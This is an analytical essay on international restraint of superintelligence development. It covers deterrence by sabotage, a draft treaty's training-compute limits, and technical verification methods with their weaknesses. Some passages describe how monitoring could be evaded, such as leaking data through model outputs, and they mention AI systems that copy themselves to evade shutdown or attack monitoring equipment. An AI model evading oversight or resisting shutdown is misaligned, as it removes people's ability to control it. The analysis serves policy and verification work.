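The troops and the base are standard examples of how a state shows that it is willing to fight, but such signals do not work for showing restraint. Suppose the United States would lose 30 in a preventive war, and domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a peaceful one. The peaceful government would give up as much as 30 to prevent the war. The aggressive one would give up as much as 130, because it would also be protecting its chance to dominate, so it would copy any sacrifice the peaceful government was willing to make. In Kydd's model of the Cold War, a concession revealed a state's intentions only if it was large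 enough compared with what was at stake later. If AI made the later stakes enormous, almost any concession today would be too small to reveal intentions.

In this example, the penalty for breaking a promise has to be at least 100, because otherwise an aggressive government would wait and then break it. Reducible costs are more promising, because nothing in principle limits their size. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. This would work best if the chips remained valuable after AI had transformed the economy, and if the host could act before American forces arrived.

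Patell and Guest also consider guarantees that would remove the option of aggression, such as an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack, or an AI system that refuses to help design weapons for conquest, whoever asks. Such guarantees would be very hard to provide. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone who has a copy of a model can easily undo its training to refuse. Rivals would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret systems without the guarantee. A system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

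Their hardest case is where everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain the decisive advantage. They conclude that credible restraint would be difficult there, though many policies combined with technical breakthroughs might achieve it. They are more hopeful about cases where rivals are uncertain, which they consider more realistic.

Uncertainty about the advantage can make American efforts to reassure China enough to prevent a war. Suppose China would risk war if it saw more than a 20 percent chance of being trampled, and American measures lower its estimate of the chance that American intentions are hostile from 90 to 60 percent. If China is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, its estimate of the chance of being trampled also falls from 90 to 60 percent, still far above the threshold. If China instead sees a 40 percent chance that such an advantage is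 possible, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, the estimate falls from about 22 to about 14 percent, which is below the threshold.

A verified ban on building superintelligence would avoid some of this difficulty, because neither country would have the power that the other fears. The fear would return if either country could restart much faster than the other. An agreement that only slows development and leaves the United States ahead would do less to reduce that fear.

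### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states restrain each other through threats instead of promises. They argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence endangers a state because the rival may lose control of the system or use it to dominate. They therefore expect states to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and a state that knows this has little reason to start one. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

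The sabotage could escalate from spying to hidden attacks that spoil a training run, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think large data centres would be very hard to protect, because burying them would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be ineffective. They also reject an American crash programme to achieve a monopoly, because satellites would easily detect it and China would not tolerate it.

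This approach has an advantage over the signals that Patell and Guest describe, because a government that can stop its rival does not have to trust it. Katzke and Futerman consider this threat of attack one of the main dangers of racing, but think it may also be enough to enforce a treaty. However, a threat of sabotage keeps the peace only if both sides agree on what would provoke it. A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually, and a data centre can be used to serve ordinary customers one month and to train a dangerous model the next.

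Mistakes could therefore be common. If forbidden bids are rare, even good intelligence can raise more false alarms than true ones, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a rival that had kept within the limits. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI inspectors could report only whether a data centre is creating a forbidden model, so that no human inspector learns the data centre's secrets. MAIM would still need much of the verification that a treaty needs, and a government that lost a data centre to a mistaken attack would have a new reason to distrust its rival.

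## A proposed treaty limiting AI training, and how compliance would be checked

States that want to keep each other from building superintelligence, whether by treaty or by threats of sabotage, need a clear line between permitted and forbidden work and a way to find out who has crossed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes both. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

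The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two would form an Executive Council that could act only by consensus. A technical body under the Council would track chips and run inspections. The ban would last until people knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

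### The training thresholds

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. These are its limits:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Above 10^23, when further training an existing model | Forbidden |

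MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same numbers. The upper limit of 10^24 operations, or a trillion trillion, is low by current standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many, and by 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10^25. Developers have already released many large models to the public, and no treaty could recall them. The draft therefore lets people keep using existing models but limits how much anyone can improve them.

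The draft's unit for chips is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, which can perform 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of this. A cluster of 10,000 then performs 10,000 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.4, or about 4×10^18, operations a second. In 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 3×10^25. This is 30 times the upper limit and 3,000 times the level at which monitoring starts. At the same utilisation, clusters of different sizes would reach the limits in these times:

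| H100 chips | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

The treaty would allow people to keep at most sixteen H100 chips together outside a monitored facility, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that these chips would need two years to reach the treaty's upper limit on training, even at lower precision and 50 percent utilisation.

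### Why the draft counts compute

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, which would address the danger more directly. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a test afterwards might come too late. A developer can estimate in advance how many operations training will take, and performing them requires chips and electricity that inspectors can detect. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty also set a numerical limit that left little room for argument, capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

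Compute is only a rough guide to danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several ways around a compute limit. Further training usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training, yet it can add important abilities. A developer can also use distillation to pass a large model's abilities to a smaller one, whose own training stays below the limit. Or it can split the training into smaller runs. One analysis found that the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8×10^23 operations, could in theory have passed as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each.

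The draft deals with some of these problems. It sets a stricter limit for further training and requires monitoring of everything a large cluster does, so splitting a run would not hide it. The technical body would also keep a list of approved training methods, which could exclude distillation. Its director could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

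The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The restrictions cover more efficient ways of training general-purpose models, methods of spreading training over many sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. The technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to supervise.

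To enforce this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so tracking many of them seems possible. It would still be much harder than monitoring data centres, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI.

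### From the factory to the register

The technical body would monitor new AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly into servers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could tell an AI chip from a phone chip by the AI chip's large memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

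Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. China's own chip factories would need the same monitoring.

The owner would have to give 14 days' notice before moving the chip, even within one country, and wait for approval. Inspectors could watch the move. The technical body would normally approve sales within the coalition and refuse sales to anyone outside it.

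When a chip arrived at a data centre, the government would record its location, type, serial number and connections to other chips in a register. It would update the register at least every 90 days. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could write off a working chip as scrap.

Between visits, the chip could help confirm its own location. A server would send it a coded message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from elsewhere.

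Under the proposed treaty, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory until its destruction, whereas American inspectors at Votkinsk watched missiles leave a factory. Governments would also have 120 days to find and register chips already in use, but the register would not reveal chips that a government had kept off it.

### One declared training run

Suppose a company wants to train a model for drug discovery on the 10,000-chip cluster, using 5×10^23 operations. The run should take about 35 hours. The company first reports its code, data and compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only approved methods, and both must agree in writing before the run starts. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities.

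Power meters show when the chips are busy. If the cluster runs at full power for 50 hours and the company has accounted for only 35, it has to explain the other 15. The meters can't show what the chips are calculating, because a climate simulation can use as much power as AI training. Ansari found no published estimate of how often detection from power use would raise false alarms. Software that combines power readings with network traffic and processor use has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to fool it.

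The company also keeps a record of what every chip did. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Inspectors check the record and add up the chip-hours accounted for. If the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run, the company has shown that none took place in the data centre.

The accounting would have to be very precise. Over 90 days, a forbidden run of 10^24 operations would take up only 3.2 percent of the cluster's work. A company could hide that run by reporting 40 percent utilisation while achieving 41.3 percent. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that calculating how efficiently a cluster could do a given job, and how much power it should then use, is an unsolved problem.

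Chips that only run finished models allow a simpler check. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but give the group only a slow link to the outside. The group could then answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated the two activities. Amodo, an engineering company, has built a prototype that limits the traffic of individual server trays.

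Hardware safeguards could eventually handle more of the compliance checks. The H100 chip already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's internal software. One proposal puts a separate guard processor next to the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. It would count operations, keep records and erase its secret keys if anyone broke in. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

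### How a rerun exposes a false record

In each step of training, the chips process some data and slightly adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A company can save the weights at regular intervals and record which data it used in between. A checker then loads the weights saved at the start of, say, the twelfth hour, repeats that hour's work and compares the result with the weights saved at the end. If the chips were training something else, the company would have to make up a result, and the rerun would produce a different one.

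The company must also be unable to rewrite the record later, so during the run it gives inspectors a hash of each saved file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Any change to the file would change its hash, but the hash does not reveal the contents. Inspectors choose which hours to check only after they have the hashes, so the company cannot prepare honest records for those hours alone. To have a good record for every hour, it would have to do the declared work as well as the secret work. The power meters should then show too much activity, unless the company did some of the work on hidden chips.

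Inspectors need to rerun only a small sample of the work. If false records cover 3.2 percent of it, about 90 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, the same forbidden run would take up 0.32 percent of the work, and inspectors would need about 920 checks for the same chance of finding one.

Reruns do not match perfectly, because the same calculation can give slightly different last digits on different chips or when its steps run in a different order. The checker has to allow for these differences, so some cheating could go undetected. Baker and colleagues also warn that a company could design code and data to pass a partial rerun.

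A rerun requires the weights, the code and the data, which a rival would most like to steal. A military data centre may also hold other secrets, and an ordinary one holds customers' private information. Baker and colleagues propose doing the reruns on small computer clusters that both countries help to guard. Once the company's files were inside a cluster, ideally only the verdict would leave it.

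The draft is much less careful about what inspectors could learn. It forbids them from removing data or storage devices, but Chinese inspectors would still have to check an American company's training code and could remember what they saw. Even a routine inspection would therefore involve a severe trade-off between transparency and security.

### Recording traffic without a shared processor

The guarded clusters can rerun only the work they receive, so inspectors also need evidence of what the main cluster did. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that records everything entering or leaving a cluster. A single recording processor would be simpler, but both governments would have to trust it, and no single test can prove to a suspicious government that a complex chip has no hidden functions.

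The device sits on the cables between the cluster and the outside world. It first rewrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a secret message, such as arbitrary connection numbers. It generates the replacements from random numbers that both sides contribute, with each side committing to its own before seeing the other's. The device then releases the packets on a fixed schedule so their timing can't carry a message either. Finally, it calculates hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the other country's inspectors.

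Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any electronics, give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. The operator can confirm that the inspectors received only hashes, and the inspectors can confirm that the operator has not altered those hashes. Later the inspectors pick some hashes, the operator produces the data behind them, and a trusted facility reruns the work. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

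The largest remaining leak is through the answers that AI models give to users. Because reruns allow for small differences, a cheat could hide about a tenth of a bit in each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Faking hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day. Exactly repeatable calculations would close most of the leak through answers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published software for them in April 2026.

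Cankaya and colleagues simulated the device in software but did not build it. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could make a demonstration device in a few months. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the initial cost of such recording would be less than 0.01 percent of that of the data centre.

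The design would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a cluster, but would not stop the cluster from doing the work. Somebody could still carry the results out on a disk, so the building would also need guards and cameras.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues organise the possible checks into six layers. They think that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself:

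| Layer | How it works | What it adds if other layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log what they run | The most detailed record, including work whose results never leave the cluster |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | A check on existing chips, even ones with poor security |
| Analogue sensors | Meters compare physical signs such as power use with the declared work | Evidence of extra work when the digital records are false |
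| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | News of hidden sites or orders to cheat, with no new technology |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Information from people who would not come forward |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies, satellites and intercepts | Evidence that does not depend on the other state's cooperation |

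If each layer had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, three would catch it 88 percent of the time and all six 98 percent. Real layers would sometimes fail together. The taps and the sensors both depend on trusted clusters to analyse what they record, and a government could weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews by frightening its engineers into silence. The best three layers would therefore be one technical layer, one that depends on staff, and national intelligence, rather than the three easiest to install. A Chinese government that suspects American chips of hidden functions would also give little weight to their logs.

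Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. They also considered only cases where thousands of chips run for several months. The draft treaty would require far more, since 10,000 chips can exceed its upper limit in three days and its monitoring starts with clusters of 17 chips.

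### What works now

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related tools by how close they are to use. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Ansari's rating | Tools |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspections in person, cloud companies' usage and billing records, rough power monitoring, analysis of trade data, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, location checks by software, limits on networks outside the chip |
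| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training by reruns, sealed guard processors, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training that starts only after several governments sign electronically, network limits built into the chip |

Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. A way to count operations on the chip could take 18 months to four years to develop, and chips that can do this would need another four years to become widespread. A programme that began today would not be complete before about 2032. The security features of AI chips were also not ready for this work in April 2026, because they could protect a job on one chip but not a job that ran across thousands.

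Ansari thinks these tools don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that an inspector could find. A government with the best laboratories could open and alter a few chips, but it could hardly do this to thousands. A flaw that someone hid in the design would be a more serious threat, because the factory would copy it into every chip.

Inspectors could start much sooner by counting chips, installing cameras, reading meters, disconnecting cables and questioning staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that they could also use AI agents to search companies' existing records. It argues that inspectors working inside laboratories and data centres would be very unlikely to miss an unapproved training run.

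That is probably true of a company whose government wants the inspectors to succeed. It is doubtful when the government runs the secret project itself, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat, because the government can then choose which records and employees the inspectors see.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, estimates that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need special hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes combining network taps and physical monitoring with rerunning computations on several different trusted machines, so that one compromised machine could not determine the result.

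*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers cruder measures, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so that a partly trained model never survives for long. It estimates that these would take about a year to introduce, and that developers would then need at least another year to find ways around them, unless AI greatly sped up their research.

The draft also requires that chips stay switched off until someone can monitor them well enough. Inspectors can confirm this without new technology. Poor verification would then cost the chips' owners money instead of putting the other country at risk. The owners would have a strong reason to pay for better monitoring tools, but also to lobby their governments to accept bad ones.

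### What happens after an alarm

A state that suspects a violation would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. In five days, 10,000 chips can perform 1.7×10^24 operations, so a forbidden run could be over before the reply arrived. The low limit gives some protection against this delay. If a dangerous model took 10^26 operations, the same cluster would need more than nine months to train it, but 100,000 chips would need only 29 days.

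The accuser could also request a challenge inspection, with access to the suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve every inspection by consensus, and the United States and China would both sit on it. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, or a ruling that it had broken the treaty, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed a complaint about its biological weapons. A refusal would be suspicious, but either government might have honest reasons for it.

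The draft would let a member take what it calls protective actions without the Council's approval if the member has credible evidence. The member should normally try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, it could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to explain its purpose publicly, say what would make it stop, and seek no territory or change of government. The other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions, and the Council would review it afterwards.

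Scher and colleagues compare this with earlier international action against arms-control violations, and their commentary cites the 2025 bombing of nuclear sites in Iran. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. It seems unlikely that the United States or China would accept a strike on its own territory because of a promise in a treaty. Between these two countries, the draft relies on much the same threats as the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, but it adds better evidence to prevent mistakes, which would be more valuable than the threats.

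### Cost, sovereignty and lost benefits

Verification equipment would probably be cheap compared with the data centres. The larger costs would come from idle chips, abandoned projects and lower share prices. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would harm industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and sacrifice useful advances. They respond that many experts see about a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI, while regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on risks hundreds of times less likely.

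Whether a government should prefer the treaty depends heavily on how likely it thinks catastrophe is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* implies that a government that put the chance at 1 percent should prefer the treaty to building superintelligence alone only if it thought catastrophe would be more than 99 times as bad as winning would be good. Many people would consider extinction that bad, but fewer would say so of a disaster humanity could survive.

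Some critics would prefer a short pause in which AI systems do most of the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to use for this work.

The objections about sovereignty are harder to answer. Ansari points out that remote off-switches would give the few states that control chip production power over everyone else. The draft makes them optional, but other countries would still be bound by rules that the United States and China could change without them. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that if one country withdrew to race, others might follow. They would offer members access to chips, and allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors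 at sensitive sites. They concede that other members might find these exceptions unfair.

Governments could also abuse the power to watch researchers and control computers. Scher and colleagues answer that an uncontrolled race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in charge of a superintelligence. They suggest control by several countries, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. These would help most in countries whose courts can already restrain the government.

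The draft would allow exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and would let people keep using existing models, to preserve the benefits of AI. In 2025 its notes said that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, but by September 2026 Amodei was warning that AI had begun to help build its successors. A treaty signed now would also have to monitor what models do after training, and Scher and colleagues don't know how difficult that would be. If governments wait longer, they may have to restrict more of AI's present uses to get the same protection.

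## What technical verification of AI cannot show

Most of the checks in MIRI's draft treaty work only on chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well such checks would work as dangerous AI takes less computing power to train. (A GPU is the most common kind of AI chip.) The paper starts from the principle that any group of chips powerful enough to break an agreement must be monitored. Inspectors then have to keep monitored chips within the rules, bring new chips under monitoring, and find hidden ones.

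The first two tasks have crude last resorts, which MIRI's draft also includes: switching off data centres that inspectors cannot check, and halting factories whose chips they cannot track. Both would still work if a dangerous model needed fewer chips, but monitoring would cost more because more people could break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten did not study how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so these tasks would probably be harder between rivals than their analysis implies.

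No one can shut down an AI training site without first finding it. As dangerous training needs less compute, the sites inspectors have to find get smaller and look more like ordinary buildings, which are much more common. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. If governments tracked all new chips from the day an agreement began, inspectors would only have to search for chips already in use.

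### Chips without a known owner

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of 20.2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. The actual number of chips is different, because one of Google's newest chips counts as 2.3 H100s, though Koopmanschap and Barten describe the total as 20.2 million chips. Epoch used company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to trace the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s to named owners. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch groups together, and 3.4 million to everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this and leave about a million unaccounted for.

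They also report that Epoch has traced 15 percent of the 20.2 million to identified facilities, but that percentage is older than the total. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which mapped 13 large American data centres holding about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received by then. The mapped share reached 26 percent at the end of March 2026 and 44 percent, across 86 sites, by mid-September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The original 15 percent was therefore low mostly because the mapping had only recently begun.

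An untraced chip isn't evidence of cheating either. Its owner may be one of dozens of small cloud companies, a government-backed project, a research laboratory or a firm that prefers its own computers. None has to tell the public what it bought. A chip may also take weeks or months to get from the seller to a working data centre. Bookkeeping errors can look like a hidden stockpile too. Until 15 April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) overstated the "Other" owners' share by about a million H100-equivalents because it did not properly subtract Oracle's chips. The error was about as large as the remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay unexplained.

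Some owners are hiding chips, though so far to evade American export controls rather than an AI treaty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an inference about how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

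A treaty, unlike a research group, could oblige every owner to declare its chips. But even if declarations and records accounted for 99 percent of the 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would remain unaccounted for, enough for 20 sites with 10,000 each.

### What satellites may miss

Large data centres are easy to find mainly because of the equipment that cools them. Here is how the visible signs change with size, according to Koopmanschap and Barten:

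| H100-class chips | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Similar units on 43 percent of American commercial buildings |

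Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites may miss sites below about 10 megawatts. The evidence for this limit is thin and comes from a single open research project by Joshua Clymer, whose software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide them. If a state is determined to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

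Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres, because many factories and cryptocurrency mines also use more than 10 megawatts around the clock. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide using more than 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, and the number using more than 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000.

A site with 10,000 chips is small by current standards. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has nearly 150 times as much computing power, according to Epoch AI. But at the utilisation assumed earlier, the small site could perform roughly ten times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 90 days. It would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in three days, another proposal's limit of 10^25 in 29 days, and the limit of 10^27 in two other proposals in eight years. A looser limit is therefore much easier to police with satellites, but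 it also permits more capable models.

The 10-megawatt threshold will also correspond to more computing power each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, 10 megawatts would support about four times as much computing after three years.

### Training across separate sites

Small hidden sites matter more because a large training run does not need one large building. In ordinary training, the chips share their adjustments to the model after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train separately for longer between exchanges, so much slower links are enough.

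Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres, each with 5,000 H100s, working as one cluster of 100,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, below the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. If splitting the work wasted enough time to raise its cost by 30 percent, which they think a government would accept, the 20 sites would pass a limit of 10^25 operations in about four days and one of 10^27 in just over a year. In 2024 they expected this method to become practical for some developers, but their evidence was limited to small demonstrations and Google's use of several well-connected data centres.

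Splitting the work also gives the other side more sites to find. If each site independently had a 5 percent chance of being found in a year, the chance that at least one of 20 would be found that year is 64 percent. Splitting helps a cheat only if each small site is far harder to find than one big one.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) includes this among 15 developments that could cost governments the option of restraining AI. Barnett works at MIRI, and his analysis assumes a treaty like MIRI's draft. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, because large models need a lot of it. Governments could also permit only smaller clusters, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might evade that check.

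### How progress wears down a fixed limit

According to estimates Barnett collected, better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how long different reductions would take, with a yearly factor of 10 added for comparison.

| Compute needed falls to | Work that needed 10,000 chips fits on | At 3 times a year | At 10 times a year | At 60 times a year |
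|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1,000 chips | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| One hundredth | 100 chips | 4.2 years | 2 years | 13 months |
| One thousandth | 10 chips | 6.3 years | 3 years | 20 months |

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations to train when governments sign a treaty with a limit of 10^24. The thousandfold safety margin then lasts more than six years at the low rate and less than two at the high one. In the last row, the work also needs fewer than the 16 chips that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep without monitoring.

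Governments could lower the limit as methods improve. If methods improve at the low rate, a limit of 10^24 would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years to have the same effect, and 16 H100s would need nearly seven months to reach it. At the high rate, the limit would have to fall to about 3×10^20, which the same chips would reach in half a day. A limit that low would cover a lot of harmless work.

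Nobody knows which rate would apply under a treaty. Researchers with fewer chips for experiments would probably make slower progress, and the draft's restrictions on research should slow it further. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions like these for restraint to last more than a few months. In his worst case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and limits on compute would be useless.

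### AI that does the research

Restrictions on research are plausible partly because few people can advance the most capable AI. A government that recruited many of them for a secret project might struggle to hide their disappearance. AI systems that can do the same research would remove this advantage.

They would also weaken the case for monitoring only large clusters. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. One hidden copy could therefore keep searching for better training methods after the treaty had stopped human researchers from doing so. For this reason, he counts a model that can substantially speed up AI research as catastrophically dangerous, even if it could not do serious harm itself. Such a model would still need chips to test new methods, and controls on large clusters would limit how many copies could work at once.

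Advanced AI systems could also attack the monitoring equipment. Scher and Thiergart cite a security study that describes its most capable attackers as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A state with AI as good as human experts might assign 100,000 copies to the same task. Inspectors could use AI too, but they could not quickly replace a safeguard built into millions of chips.

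### Deletion that nobody can prove

Inspectors could confirm that an SS-20 missile was gone by watching the other side destroy it, but watching a company delete an AI model confirms only that one copy is gone. The weights of the best freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Training also produces many copies, because developers run the same weights on many chips and save them repeatedly.

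Tamper-proof training records would not rule out a secret copy of the model's weights. Barnett notes that attackers may be able to extract them from the hardware, and that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Watching a government delete its copies of a model should barely change an observer's estimate of whether it kept a secret one, because a government with a secret copy can delete the others just as publicly as an honest government can. An observer who put the chance of a secret copy at 30 percent beforehand should still put it at about 30 percent afterwards. Iraq's weapons existed in fixed numbers, so inspectors could have counted them if they had been present when Iraq destroyed them, but a developer can make another copy of a model at any time.

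Once a dangerous model exists, a treaty therefore has to control the computers that could run it, including small clusters. This may be impossible if the developer has published the weights. A system that could copy itself to new computers and evade shutdown would be even harder to contain. Barnett concludes that it would cost far less never to train such a model, and this is the strongest argument for limiting training before anyone knows exactly where the danger begins.

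### Detecting a violation before it pays

An agreement can work even if inspectors cannot find every hidden chip, as long as they would probably discover a violation before the violator benefited from it. The time a violation takes therefore matters. As a rough example, suppose a state hides 10,000 chips to train a model that needs 10^26 operations, and its rival has a 10 percent chance of discovering the project in any month.

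| Start of the secret training | Time needed | Chance of discovery before it ends |
|---|---|---|
| When the treaty begins | 9.6 months | 64% |
| One year later, with progress of 3 times a year | 3.2 months | 29% |
| Two years later, with progress of 3 times a year | 1.1 months | 11% |
| One year later, with progress of 60 times a year | 5 days | 2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a 64 percent chance of detection and effective response would deter a government that could gain 5 by racing alone, but not one that could gain 10, which would take a 75 percent chance. The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out the months a secret project would need to gather chips, hire staff and run trials, when somebody could report it. Research limits that slowed progress from 60 to 3 times a year would raise the chance of discovery after one year from 2 to 29 percent.

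The chance that a whistleblower or spy exposes a secret project depends on how many people know about it, not on the size of its cooling towers. If each insider had a 0.5 percent chance of revealing the project in a given year, a project with 200 insiders would have a 63 percent chance of being exposed that year, and one with 20 insiders a 10 percent chance. These estimates may be too high if the workers are frightened. The Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people for about 15 years before Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected.

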